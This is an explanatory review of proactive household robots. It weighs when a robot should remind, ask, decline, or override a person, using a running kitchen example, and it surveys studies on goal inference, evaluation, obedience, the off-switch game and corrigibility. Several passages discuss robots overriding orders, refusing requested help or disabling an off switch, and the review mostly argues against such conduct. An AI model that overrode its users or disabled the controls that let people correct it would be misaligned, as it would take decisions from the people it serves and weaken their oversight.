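In Ana's kitchen, the assumption could keep the robot from reminding her in time. At 8:15, speaking is worth 2.5. Hindsight optimization values a one-minute wait at 0.375 × 9.3 = 3.5, because it assumes that by 8:16 the robot will know whether she needs the reminder, so the robot waits. If Ana keeps chopping, the same comparison favours waiting at 8:16, at 8:17 and every minute after that, until the reminder is worthless. The robot won't ask her either, because it expects to learn the answer without asking.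 The earlier comparison between speaking at 8:15 and at 8:18 avoids this by allowing for the chance that the robot will still be unsure.

### Helping several goals at once

The main advantage of averaging over goals is that the robot can start helping before it has identified the person's goal. Javdani and colleagues compare this with "predict-then-act" methods, in which the robot waits until one goal seems likely enough, then helps with only that goal. For example, if a robot hand is some distance from two cups, moving forward brings it closer to both. But if the hand is directly between them, no movement helps with both, so the robot has to wait for the person to steer.

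In the first test of the idea, ten people used joysticks to make a robot arm pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Participants were faster and moved the joysticks less when the arm helped with all the likely goals. However, they felt more in control with the predict-then-act method and tended to prefer it, although the difference in preference wasn't statistically significant. One participant recognised that the new method was faster but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

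In the next, harder task, people used a joystick to line up a fork with one of three pieces of food, switching between modes to control different movements of the robot arm. The analysis covered 22 people, who made five attempts with each of four control methods. The predict-then-act method's confidence level was too low for it to help for 69% of the time, and took an average of 29 seconds to reach the threshold. By then people had done the most difficult part, turning the fork to face downwards.

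With the averaging method, participants succeeded more often and finished faster than with predict-then-act, and this time they preferred it. A fully automatic arm was even faster, but it chose the food itself, and one person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". The results suggest that people will give up some control if the help comes when they need it, but still want to choose the goal.

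In a third study, 28 people tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped them. The averaging robot kept adjusting as the person moved from box to box. People spent less time waiting for it than for the predict-then-act robot, and less time with their hands dangerously close to the robot's. They didn't clearly finish the whole job sooner, partly because the predict-then-act robot could use a more efficient motion planner once it had chosen a box.

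These tasks all lasted a few minutes at most, and the inference method assumed that the person's goal didn't change during each task. Ana's robot can use the same principle to put out a container or clear the counter, but most of the help she might want at 8:15 is useful for only one of her possible plans.

### Weighing every goal or committing to one

Shen and colleagues, whose two-level goal inference was described earlier, compare the same two approaches in simulated grids of rooms. A simulated person has to collect keys and open doors to reach one of two to six possible goals. For each action it could take, the helper multiplies the number of steps the action would save for each goal by the probability of that goal, then adds the results. It chooses the action with the highest total.

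In one of their examples, the person needs 17 steps to reach the red goal alone and 11 if the helper opens the blue door, a saving of 6. Suppose opening the red door instead would save 8 steps on the way to the green goal, and that neither door helps with the other goal. When the goals are equally likely, opening the red door has the higher expected saving, 4 steps against 3 for the blue door. After the person takes a few steps towards the blue key, the probability that their goal is the red one rises to about 80%. The expected saving is then 4.8 steps for the blue door and 1.6 for the red door.

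The table shows the average number of steps each helper saved:

| Helper | All tests | Two goals | Six goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs goals by their probability | 13.71 | 14.42 | 11.57 |
| Commits once a goal passes a threshold | 12.03 | 14.53 | 10.53 |
| Treats all goals as equally likely | 10.14 | 13.29 | 8.20 |
| Commits after watching six steps | 9.93 | 11.44 | 8.08 |
| Uses the nearest key and door | 4.13 | 1.86 | 5.90 |

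Without help, the journey took 40.04 steps on average. A helper that weighed the possible goals cut this by about a third, and one that committed to a goal at a threshold cut it by slightly less. With two goals, committing was marginally better. A helper that made no inferences about the goal still saved 10 steps, so much of the benefit came from working out which doors mattered.

The comparison is a little unfair to the helper that committed to a goal, because its threshold was low. It committed once a goal's probability was five percentage points above an equal share, which is 55% with two goals and about 22% with six. A helper that waited for 80%, or reconsidered when the evidence changed, might have done better, although the feeding study shows that a high threshold can delay help for too long.

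Shen and colleagues write that weighing the goals worked best however often the simulated person moved at random, but their results include an exception. With 40% random moves, the journey took 64.11 steps with the threshold helper and 65.35 with the helper that weighed the goals. This may be a fluke, because the threshold helper's journeys took longer with both 30% random moves (69.32 steps) and 50% (87.07 steps).

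These tests left out several things that matter in a kitchen. The helper could walk through walls, faced no penalty for its own effort, and couldn't ask questions. The simulated person also noticed every open door immediately and changed route to use it.

People may not notice that a robot has helped. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability*, therefore require that unrequested help reduce the person's own work, that the person be able to see that it does, and that the robot take into account the time the person spends waiting for it. In their example, someone is searching a building for a medical kit. A robot finds the kit and shows the person that the kit is in its wagon, then leaves the wagon in a particular room. If the robot had moved the kit without being seen, the person would still have had to search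 every room.

Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the robot already knows the person's goal, but their requirements are at least as useful when it doesn't. If the robot puts out a container while Ana's back is turned, she may fetch another. If the robot takes ten minutes to peel carrots that she could peel in four, she would be better off without its help.

### Acting on a predicted outcome

A robot can sometimes have a good reason to help without knowing what the person intends. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues, 2022) combines goal inference with a system that looks for bad outcomes. This second system predicts what is likely to happen next and scores how desirable each situation is from 0 to 1. It rates each possible action by the smaller of two numbers: how bad the future would be without the action, and how good the future would be with it. An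 action therefore scores highly only if there is a serious problem and the action would solve it.

In one simulated example, a person is packing for a hike. A robot that only infers intentions sees the backpack, works out that the person is going hiking and fetches a water bottle. It then announces that everything is ready, although rain or hail is on the way. A robot that only predicts outcomes offers to wash the breakfast dishes and later warns about the weather, but does not help with the packing.

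The combined robot chooses whichever action has the higher score. It fetches the bottle (0.5) rather than washing the dishes (0.4), and then warns about the weather rather than saying that everything is ready, which scores 0.5. The warning scores 1.0 if the robot considers the worst possible outcome, and 0.6 if it considers the mildest.

Neither score accounts for how likely the bad weather is. A remote chance of hail would produce the same 1.0 as near-certain hail, so a cautious robot could warn people constantly. Multiplying each outcome by its probability, as Horvitz's rule does, would avoid this. The example also depends on scores that Buyukgoz and colleagues chose themselves, and they tested it in only one simulated scenario, without real users.

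Predicting outcomes would help Ana's robot with some problems but not others. Being late is bad only if she means to go to work, so the robot still needs to infer her intentions. But if she puts on her coat and walks out with the stove on, the robot can warn her without working out where she is going, because a pot burning in an empty flat is bad wherever she goes.

### Acting on a visible change

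Robots also need to decide when to reconsider whether to help. A robot that checks constantly wastes computation and may judge an action before the person has finished it. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead has a robot arm respond after someone finishes changing something on a table. The system uses a depth camera to detect that objects have moved, then waits for the scene to settle. A vision-language model compares pictures from before and after the change and chooses whether to move an object or wait.

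The test used 120 changes across three tasks. In one, the person laid out most of a sum in numbered blocks, and the robot had to add the answer. In another, the person sorted fruit and vegetables onto two mats and left the last item for the robot. In the third, the person put down a peeler, and the robot had to move a potato to the chopping board.

The robot responded appropriately in 95.0% of cases, either by making the right move or by asking a question that led to it. Telling it the rules of the task made almost no difference (95.8%). But when it checked the scene every one or two seconds instead of waiting for a completed change, it responded appropriately in only 32% and 28% of cases respectively, because it often based its plan on a scene that was still changing.

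The robot was worse at recognising when it should do nothing. In 60 further cases, no available object was suitable, for example because none of the blocks completed the sum. The robot held back in 76.7% of these cases and moved an object in the rest. When given explicit instructions, it held back in only 50%, perhaps because being told to complete a sum made it more likely to move a block.

An earlier experiment by the same team, reported in *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), showed a similar weakness. It used only the number blocks, in 40 trials. The robot completed 95% of the sums whose answer was among the blocks, but correctly waited in only 60% of the trials where the answer was missing. This is a serious problem for a household robot because most of what people do at home calls for no help.

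A visible change is a good trigger for the robot to reconsider its choice in the stew example, because it can do so as soon as Ana puts the beef and onions on the counter. But if she lost track of time while reading, nothing in the room would move, so the robot would also need to check at set times, such as 15 minutes before she usually leaves.

### What the robot should do at 8:15

When the ingredients appear on the counter, the robot's best option is to ask, "Are you going in today?" If Ana says no, the robot can peel the carrots. If she says yes, the question has probably already reminded her of the time, and the robot can help her put the food away.

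Ana may not answer. LookOut treated silence as a sign that the user was busy, but here it could also mean that Ana is absorbed in cooking and has lost track of time. Suppose the chance that she ignores the question is 50% if she has lost track of time and 25% if she isn't leaving. Her silence then raises the probability that she has lost track from 37.5% to 55%. If it is now 8:18, a reminder is worth 0.55 × 8 − 0.45 × 2 = 3.5, so the robot should tell her the time.

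If Ana hears the reminder and carries on chopping, the robot has strong evidence that she isn't leaving. Suppose nine in ten people who had lost track of time would react, while those who weren't leaving would carry on. Then the probability that she still needs to be told falls to 11%. By 8:20 the probability needed to justify another reminder has risen to 23%, so the robot should not remind her again.

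## Whether a robot should correct a person who seems to be making a mistake

Ana has heard the reminder and is still chopping. The robot could leave it there, or it could refuse to peel the carrots, or turn off the stove. Sun and colleagues expect an intelligent robot to recognise which human actions it should help with and which it should correct, and they want it to side with long-term intentions over short-term ones. They don't set out their reasoning step by step, but it seems to be this:

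1. People sometimes act against their own long-term aims.
2. A robot can detect when they do.
3. A person's long-term aim has more authority than what she is doing now.
4. So the robot should serve the long-term aim.

The system sends a query and offers help, which is much more modest than correcting a person. None of the experiments tested how people respond to a correction.

### Forgetting is real but rare

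The argument requires only that people sometimes act against their own aims, and the diary study by Haas and colleagues provides examples. The students themselves said that they had forgotten some of their intentions, so nobody else had to decide what their aims were. However, they forgot only about 3% of their intentions and missed many more for other reasons. This gives some support to a sceptic who denies that people act against their own aims and says that they have simply changed their minds.

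Rare mistakes are harder to detect because most alerts about them are false alarms. But a robot doesn't have to be sure before it speaks. If there is a 37.5% chance that a person is making a mistake, the robot can ask a question or give a reminder, since either does little harm if she actually has the day off. This argument doesn't extend to physical interventions such as turning off the stove.

### Aims that the person still holds

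Sun and colleagues think people can be wise in the long run and still make mistakes in the moment. They infer a person's long-term aims from patterns of behaviour, but those patterns may not reveal what the person values. The robot would have better evidence if Ana had said last night that she was going in today.

Even then, she can change her mind. If she decided at 8:10 to stay at home because her sister is visiting, that replaces last night's decision, and a robot would not help her by holding her to the earlier one. Longer-term aims are not always wiser, either. Someone who has planned for months to work every weekend may do better to spend this one with a friend.

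If Ana has lost track of time, she hasn't changed her mind. She would tell the robot, if it asked, that she still means to go. Her aim takes priority over the stew because she still has that aim, and it would even if she had formed it only an hour ago.

The psychologist Alia Martin gives a harder case in Victoria University of Wellington's *Little helpers*. A friend who is trying to quit smoking asks for a cigarette, and refusing might serve his long-term goals better. Unlike Ana, the friend knows what he is doing. If he has told people to refuse him, they have his permission to do so. If he hasn't, anyone who withholds the cigarette is choosing for him between two incompatible things he wants.

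The claim that a long-term aim outranks the present action is therefore more convincing if it is limited to cases where the person would still endorse the aim after noticing the conflict. The robot can test this with just a reminder that points out the conflict, then see what the person does.

### Four ways to serve a long-term aim

Even if Ana ought to leave, it doesn't follow that the robot may make her. "Serving" her aim could mean any of these:

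| Response | In Ana's kitchen | What it takes from her |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | "That stew needs two hours" | A moment's attention |
| Reminding | "It's 8:15, and you usually leave at 8:30" | Attention, and perhaps some pride |
| Declining to help | The robot refuses to peel the carrots | Help that she asked for |
| Acting against her choice | The robot turns off the stove | The choice itself, until she reverses it |

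Informing and reminding leave the decision with Ana, so the robot can serve her aim without claiming a right to enforce it. The other two responses need more justification and often add little.

Suppose getting to work on time is worth 10 to Ana if she means to go. A reminder gets her there nine times in ten, so it is worth 9 on average. Turning off the stove always gets her there, so it is worth 10. If she isn't leaving, the reminder is worth −2 and turning off the stove is worth −10. The reminder is better than silence once the probability that she has lost track of time passes 2/11, or 18%. Turning off the stove is better than the reminder only once that probability passes 8/9, or 89%.

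The robot could remind her first and turn off the stove only if she ignored the reminder. But if she ignored it, the probability that she had lost track of time would fall to 11%, so turning off the stove would be worth about −7.8.

Declining to help has a different weakness. If Ana has lost track of time and the robot silently refuses to peel the carrots, she will peel them herself and be even later. If the robot explains why it is refusing, the explanation is what helps her, and the robot could have given it as a reminder without refusing. Refusing also denies Ana help she asked for, whereas a robot that is unsure about her morning can hold back from offering to peel carrots without depriving her of anything.

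### When overriding a request still counts as helping

Young children sometimes override requests. In *When kids know better* (2013), the psychologists Alia Martin and Kristina Olson had an experimenter ask three-year-olds for objects she needed for a task, such as a cup for pouring water. Sometimes the cup she asked for had a hole in it, and a working cup was within reach. According to the BPS Research Digest (2013), the 19 children in the first study handed over the requested object 97.4% of the time when it worked, but only 31.6% of the time when it was broken. They usually replaced a broken object with a working one, often with an explanation.

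The children were willing to hand over broken objects when the damage didn't matter. They tended to give the experimenter whatever she asked for when she wanted objects to throw in the bin. They also gave her the broken cup when she wanted to cut circles in play dough, since the hole didn't affect the cutting. Some warned adults who were about to make a mistake. Medical Xpress' *Young children may go above and beyond when helping adults* (2013) describes warnings about an empty crayon box and a wet sweatshirt.

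These swaps are easy to accept as help because the experimenter had stated her goal, didn't seem to know the cup was broken, and got everything she wanted from the other cup. If Ana asks for a pan with a loose handle, a robot that brings an undamaged one and explains why is helping her in the same way. If the robot turns off the stove, it is replacing her stated goal with one it has inferred.

Martin, Lin and Olson, in *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, call the cup swap a mild form of paternalism. Paternalism is strong when the helper overrides something the person knowingly wants. They tested this with 100 five-year-olds, who could send a snack to a child on a video screen. The child asked for chocolate and, in some groups, also agreed with their mother that eating it always made the child sick.

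| Alternative to chocolate | Sent chocolate, no known risk | Sent chocolate, knowing it would make the child sick |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit snacks | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Carrots | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Another 20 children were asked for carrots and mostly sent them. So the five-year-olds were willing to override a request when doing so was good for the other child, but mainly if they could offer something else the child would enjoy.

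Children also expect this from others. In *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping* (Yang and Liberman), 502 children aged 3 to 12 heard a story about someone who unknowingly asked for a broken cup. In the first study, when the person wanted to drink water, 48 of 71 children expected the helper to give the working cup instead. When the person wanted the cup to hold a ball, which either cup could do, only 31 of 74 expected this, no different from chance. In the second study, the cup was for water again, and most children expected an enemy to hand over the broken one as requested. They seem to have understood that following an instruction to the letter can be unfriendly.

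Children's behavior can't settle how a robot should act, and adults may forgive a three-year-old for an override that would annoy them in a machine. Still, the experiments suggest that people judge help by the goal behind a request, at least when they know the goal.

### When a robot gains by disobeying

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) work out mathematically when overriding a person's order leads to a better outcome. In their model, a person orders an action at each step and the robot chooses whether to obey. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each feature of it, such as speed or tidiness, matters. The robot estimates these weights from her orders, some of which are mistakes. The robot's advantage is the average value of its actions minus the average value of the actions she ordered.

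If the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its best estimate of what she wants does at least as well on average as obeying her, and does better unless she always gives the best order. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain over obeying, but it learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence.

The result reverses if the robot's model is missing something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Suppose Ana's robot has weights for punctuality and for dinner but none for seeing her sister. It will treat an order to start the stew at 8:15 as a mistake, and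 the more confident it is in the other weights, the more likely it is to refuse.

Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own judgment. For each order, it also checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. If the robot's model is complete, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, the check improved the performance of robots with missing features and did not harm that of the others. It relies on maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable.

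In a home, ten orders may not be enough to reveal that a robot's model is incomplete. If Ana's sister first visits in the sixth week, a robot that passed its trial in the first week would have no warning of this. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### When a robot should let the person decide

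A robot can also announce what it would like to do and give the person a chance to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares this with acting immediately and with not acting. In Ana's kitchen, the robot could turn off the stove, leave it on, or say "I'd like to turn off the stove" and wait for her answer.

If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad. Suppose turning off the stove is worth 10 if Ana has lost track of time and −10 if she hasn't, and the robot is 60% sure that she has. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will stop the robot whenever it is wrong.

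Now suppose Ana sometimes answers wrongly. When the two stakes are equal, as here, waiting is better than acting at once only if the probability that she answers correctly is higher than the robot's confidence. A robot that is 60% sure should wait if she is right more than 60% of the time, but one that is 95% sure should wait only if she is right more than 95% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general condition for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution. It should wait if:

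σ² × s > |μ| × c

Here μ is the value the robot expects the action to have, and σ² is the variance, which measures how uncertain the robot is about that value. s measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's true value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for her decision when it is uncertain or her judgement is good, and less when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad.

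This makes overconfidence dangerous. If the robot is 95% sure but right only 60% of the time, it will bypass Ana even if she decides correctly nine times in ten. It then gets an average of 2 instead of the 5 it would have got by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out the opposite problem, that a very uncertain robot leaves so much to the person that it is hardly useful.

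The game doesn't account for the annoyance of being asked. It also assumes that the robot can learn only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

### Recognising a correction

A robot is corrigible if people can correct it, which requires the robot to recognise their actions as corrections. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a robot that infers goals by inverse planning can fail to recognise them.

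In one example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot estimates only a 25% chance of this.

The person puts her block at the side. This is the only sensible move for A and one of two equally good moves for B, so it is twice as likely under A. The probability of A rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%. B is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting her own block on top wouldn't have helped her either. If the robot initially gives B a probability above two-thirds, no move by the person can make A more likely than B before the robot places the last block.

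The proposed solution is a robot that assumes people choose moves partly to influence it. Someone who wanted B would put her block on top, because that leaves no doubt about her goal. If she puts it at the side instead, the robot infers that she wants A, however unlikely A seemed before. The robot becomes certain after one move, provided that both it and the person reason almost perfectly.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works when each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't slow down the task. They tested it by calculation on the block example, without human participants. The same idea would let Ana's robot treat her chopping after the reminder as an answer, although chopping alone fits both explanations. That is sensible if she heard the reminder, but the robot would be confidently wrong if she missed it because she was wearing headphones. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac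 argue that such robots give people more control even when the robot's model of the person is inaccurate.

### Telling a robot which value comes first

Ana could avoid some of these problems by telling the robot in advance to prioritize her freedom to decide over her punctuality. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested whether vision-language models used in robotics can follow instructions like this. Their dataset, RobotValues, has 8,707 household scenes with 59,612 possible actions. In one scene, the hallway floor is wet and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could mop the floor to make it safe, or it could comfort the woman.

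Language models wrote the scenes, predicted how the people affected would react to each action, and labelled the main value behind each action. An image generator then produced a picture from the robot's point of view. To make the homes more varied, Han and colleagues based the characters on survey respondents from 64 countries. Automatic filters and a manual check of the images removed nearly half of the original 16,000 scenarios.

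When Han and colleagues let ten models choose freely, the models tended to favour safety and accommodating people's routines over privacy. The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched their own choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted. Random guessing would have scored about 20%. Failing to understand the actions explained only part of this, because models scored only 16% to 29% in the conflicting cases even when they correctly identified which value an action served.

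Fine-tuning on RobotValues improved one small model from 18% to 78% in the conflicting cases. Most of the models tested had only two to eight billion parameters, so larger ones may follow such instructions better. The labels also came from language models rather than from people living with robots. Still, a robot built on one of the tested models without this fine-tuning might keep steering Ana back to her routine after she had told it not to.

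OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says that, as well as following instructions, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version explains how memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. The new version also asks models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

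By that standard, telling Ana the time is good help, but turning off her stove is not. The Spec covers OpenAI's models in general, not kitchen robots specifically. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is a request for help with a stew at 8:15 from someone who may have forgotten about work.

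### Dementia and danger

The case for stopping at a reminder assumes that the person can understand and act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the child an off switch. They stress that this is because of the child's limited ability to reason, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. Similarly, Milli and colleagues say a car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches to manual driving by accident.

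An adult with dementia can be partly in the same position as the child. Before the reminder, the robot estimated a 55% probability that Ana had lost track of time. If she had dementia and took in only three in ten reminders, her carrying on would lower that only to 46%, rather than 11%. The robot would then have good reason to try again in simpler words, or to prompt her one step at a time, as in the handwashing trials with people who have dementia.

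Ana's past is also a less reliable guide. If at eighty she gets dressed for a job she left fifteen years ago, her actions fit decades of routine, so a robot that compares the two will find no mismatch and may help her out of the door. If she was a vegetarian all her life and now asks for sausages, it isn't clear whether her old conviction or her present enjoyment should count for more. A robot has no special authority to decide, and a diagnosis alone doesn't show that she can't choose what to eat. Ana can settle some of these questions in advance while she is able to, and her family and carers can help with the rest.

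When a mistake could be dangerous, the robot should step in at a lower probability of error, whatever the person's capacity. Suppose Ana has left a pan of oil smoking while she answers the door. If preventing a fire does 100 times as much good as turning off the stove needlessly does harm, the robot should turn it off once the probability of a fire passes 1/101, or about 1%. It doesn't need to infer her long-term aims, since she almost certainly doesn't want a fire, and her neighbours' interests count too. It should then tell her what it has done and let her turn the stove back on.

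Locking the front door because she might walk into traffic restricts her much more. If preventing an accident is also worth 1,000 but locking her in needlessly does harm worth 500, the threshold rises to a one-in-three chance of an accident. On most days the robot's evidence would fall far short of that, and it could walk with her or call someone instead.

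## How the methods perform when people respond to the help

SLaTe-PRO, GLOBE and similar systems for learning routines got their scores from replays of recorded days. A program plays back the recording, the robot's model predicts or chooses an action, and the program compares that action with what the person did next. The person in the recording can't react to the robot. The same systems do much worse in closed-loop evaluations, where a real or simulated person responds to what the robot does.

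Suppose Ana's robot puts her travel mug by the coffee maker at 7:30 on a day when she is staying at home. In a replay, this counts as one error, and the recorded Ana still takes her usual mug from the cupboard. In her real kitchen, the travel mug is in the way, so she moves it to the sink. The robot infers from the mug in the sink that she has finished her coffee, so it puts away the milk she was about to use. That night, the robot retrains on a record that shows the travel mug out on a day at home, which makes it more likely to repeat the mistake.

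Replays are still common because recordings are cheap and plentiful. *ProAct* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of proactive help built from 5,383 videos of 75 tasks. Yang and colleagues' system, which chooses between acting and staying silent, scored an F1 of 42% on recorded video when they specified what kind of help to give, compared with 32% for GPT-6. It intervened at the wrong moment about twice an hour, compared with about 150 times for GPT-6. When they gave the system only its general duties, it did so about 11 times an hour. These results are useful measures of timing, but people in a recording can't respond to the help by undoing it or starting to avoid the robot.

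### Why a replay flatters the robot

Patel and Chernova identify two assumptions behind replays, one of which is that the robot only meets situations like those in its training data. They use a simple model to show how this assumption can fail. In the model, the robot starts with some chance of making an error at each step, and each error raises that chance by a fixed amount because it makes the home less like the training data.

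If the robot starts with a 10% chance of error at each step and each error adds one percentage point, it is wrong at every step after 90 errors. Those 90 errors take about 235 steps on average, compared with about 900 if the chance stayed at 10%. With one step every ten minutes from six in the morning until midnight, 235 steps take just over two days.

The model assumes that the robot never recovers from an error, but a person who puts things back returns the robot to a familiar situation. The model therefore shows how a modest error rate can grow, but not how quickly it would grow in a home.

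The other assumption is that people keep the same goals whatever the robot does. In Patel and Chernova's example, a busy person always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot makes the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make a vegetable omelette instead of scrambled eggs. The omelette is a better breakfast, but a robot that has learned only from the recordings can't prepare for it.

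### Two simulated users

To measure the effect, Patel and Chernova ran a closed-loop test in VirtualHome, a household simulator, using the routines of the three HOMER+ households. The robot could only move objects. They tried two kinds of simulated user:

- The scripted user follows the recorded day, skips any move the robot has already made, and fetches objects from wherever the robot has left them.
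- The language-model user also reacts to the robot. GPT-4o-mini receives the day's history and the person's planned moves for the next two hours. It then decides whether to accept the robot's action, undo it, or take the object to where the person will need it.

If the robot leaves a cereal bowl on the counter instead of the table, the scripted user carries it to the table at the usual time, while the language-model user may eat at the counter. Each system retrained every five days on all the data so far, including the results of its own actions.

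The measures compare the person's moves with those in the original recording. Suppose the recording has 100 moves. The robot makes 30 of them correctly, so the person skips those. The person makes 60 as usual and makes the other 10 from the wrong starting place because the robot misplaced the object. The person also makes 5 extra moves to undo the robot's actions. The net saving is 30 − 5 = 25 moves, or 25%, and the robot has disturbed 10% of the moves.

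F1 combines precision and recall as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here the robot was right 30 times and wrong 15 times, so precision is 30/45, or 0.67. It missed 60 moves it could have made, so recall is 30/90, or 0.33. F1 is therefore 0.44.

SLaTe-PRO's F1 fell from 0.634 in a replay to 0.264 with the scripted user and 0.216 with the language-model user. The F1 of STREAK, a network Bartoli and colleagues designed to avoid forgetting old routines, fell from 0.677 in a replay to 0.296 with the scripted user and 0.002 with the language-model user.

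The table shows moves as a percentage of those in the recording. GAP is Patel and Chernova's system. The plain language model is GPT-4o-mini, which predicted the person's next moves from up to 14 days of records. The oracle is given the recorded future and acts one step ahead.

| System | Net saved, language-model user | Disturbed, language-model user | Net saved, scripted user | Disturbed, scripted user |
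|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| STREAK | −159.9 | 10.6 | 20.3 | 48.3 |
| Plain language model | −174.5 | 62.1 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| GAP | 17.7 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 10.1 |
| Oracle | 44.4 | 8.2 | 51.3 | 8.8 |

With a net saving of −159.9%, someone who would have moved 50 objects in a day has to make about 80 more moves because of the robot. Patel and Chernova got this result after limiting STREAK to two actions per step with this user.

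The results depend heavily on the simulated user. STREAK and the plain language model each saved about a fifth of the scripted user's moves, but more than doubled the language-model user's work. No one has checked which simulated user behaves more like a person. The language-model user, GPT-4o-mini, is a small, old model and may undo things that most people would leave alone. Its weak performance as a robot is also little evidence of what current models could do. It is safer to conclude that replays greatly overstated the performance of SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, since both F1 scores fell by more than half even with the scripted user.

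Patel and Chernova also measured the effect of learning from data altered by the robot's help. In a separate test with the scripted user, the robot only watched until the last five days, so it trained on what the person did alone. SLaTe-PRO then saved 24.2% of moves instead of 16.6%, and GAP saved 36.1% instead of 30.8%. STREAK did far worse, saving 0.4% instead of 20.3%, perhaps because its design suits data that keeps changing.

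Deleting the robot's mistakes from the training data doesn't solve the problem. When Patel and Chernova left out the actions that the person rejected, the net saving fell by 14.3 percentage points and disturbed moves rose by 19.1 points. They suggest that the cleaned data looked even less like the home where the robot had to work.

### How GAP works

GAP, which stands for grounding, anticipation and planning, works in five steps:

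1. **Naming goals.** As a language model goes through each day's log of object movements, it reuses old goal names where it can, and merges or renames them when necessary. "Cereal for breakfast" becomes "cereal or oatmeal breakfast" after the first day with oatmeal.
2. **Drawing a task graph for each goal.** Each point on the graph is a movement, such as taking the milk to the table. GAP records when it usually happens after the activity starts, and how often each movement follows another.
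3. **Inferring the current goal.** A particle filter keeps 1,000 guesses about what the person is doing, each with up to three activities in progress. It explains every new action as the next part of an activity, the start of another, or something unclear.
4. **Predicting the next goal.** A transformer makes this prediction from the name, start time, end time and duration of each past goal.
5. **Choosing what to move.** A planner lists useful movements for the current and next goals. It holds back if an earlier step with the same object isn't finished, if it is too early, or if the person tends to undo that kind of help.

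For each movement, the planner learns a separate limit on how early it can help, starting at 30 minutes ahead. Each success raises the limit by about 1.7 minutes and each rejection lowers it by about 3.3, so the limit settles where the person rejects one attempt in three. If Ana keeps putting her breakfast bowl back in the cupboard, the robot will bring it out later and less often.

GAP achieved 40% of the oracle's net saving with the language-model user and 60% with the scripted one. Even the oracle saved only about half of the moves, because people often move several objects within the same ten-minute step, which leaves no time to help with the later ones.

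Help with future goals was less reliable than help with current ones. With the language-model user, 53% of GAP's actions for future goals were right, compared with 62% for current goals. With the scripted user, the figures were 64% and 80%. If each right action saves a person one move and each wrong action takes one move to undo, 100 actions at 53% precision save 53 moves and add 47, for a net saving of six. At 62%, the net saving is 24. Helping with future goals is therefore barely worthwhile at 53% precision, even when the goal is only an hour away.

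The test used only simulated users, who could bring a recorded goal forward but couldn't adopt a new one, and it counted every move as equal effort. GAP is good evidence that a robot should model goals and learn from rejection when it sets out bowls. But the robot couldn't speak, so GAP didn't test reminders, such as telling Ana that she is about to be late.

### Simulated people with lasting traits

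*COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests assistance over several days with simulated people whose intentions vary. A language model simulates each person using a personality profile and a memory of what the person did earlier that day. At the start of each hour from 9 a.m., the person forms an intention, such as setting the dinner table, and divides it into three or five tasks. The robot sees only the first task and has to infer the rest. In the evening, the person gives the robot feedback.

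The robot uses this feedback to build a profile of the person. A vision-language model suggests possible intentions, and a trained classifier removes those that don't fit the profile and the time of day. The robot then proposes and filters tasks in the same way. Ma and colleagues scored its choices with a success rate based on F1.

The robot was also tested with six real people in two ways. In one test, it worked from five days of intentions the participants had recorded. In the other, the participants took the place of the language model and typed their choices into the simulation. The table gives success rates on the final day.

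| Setting | Simulated people | Simulated people, without learning traits | Real people's recorded days | Real people typing choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one home, 5 days | 0.505 | 0.481 | 0.498 | 0.488 |
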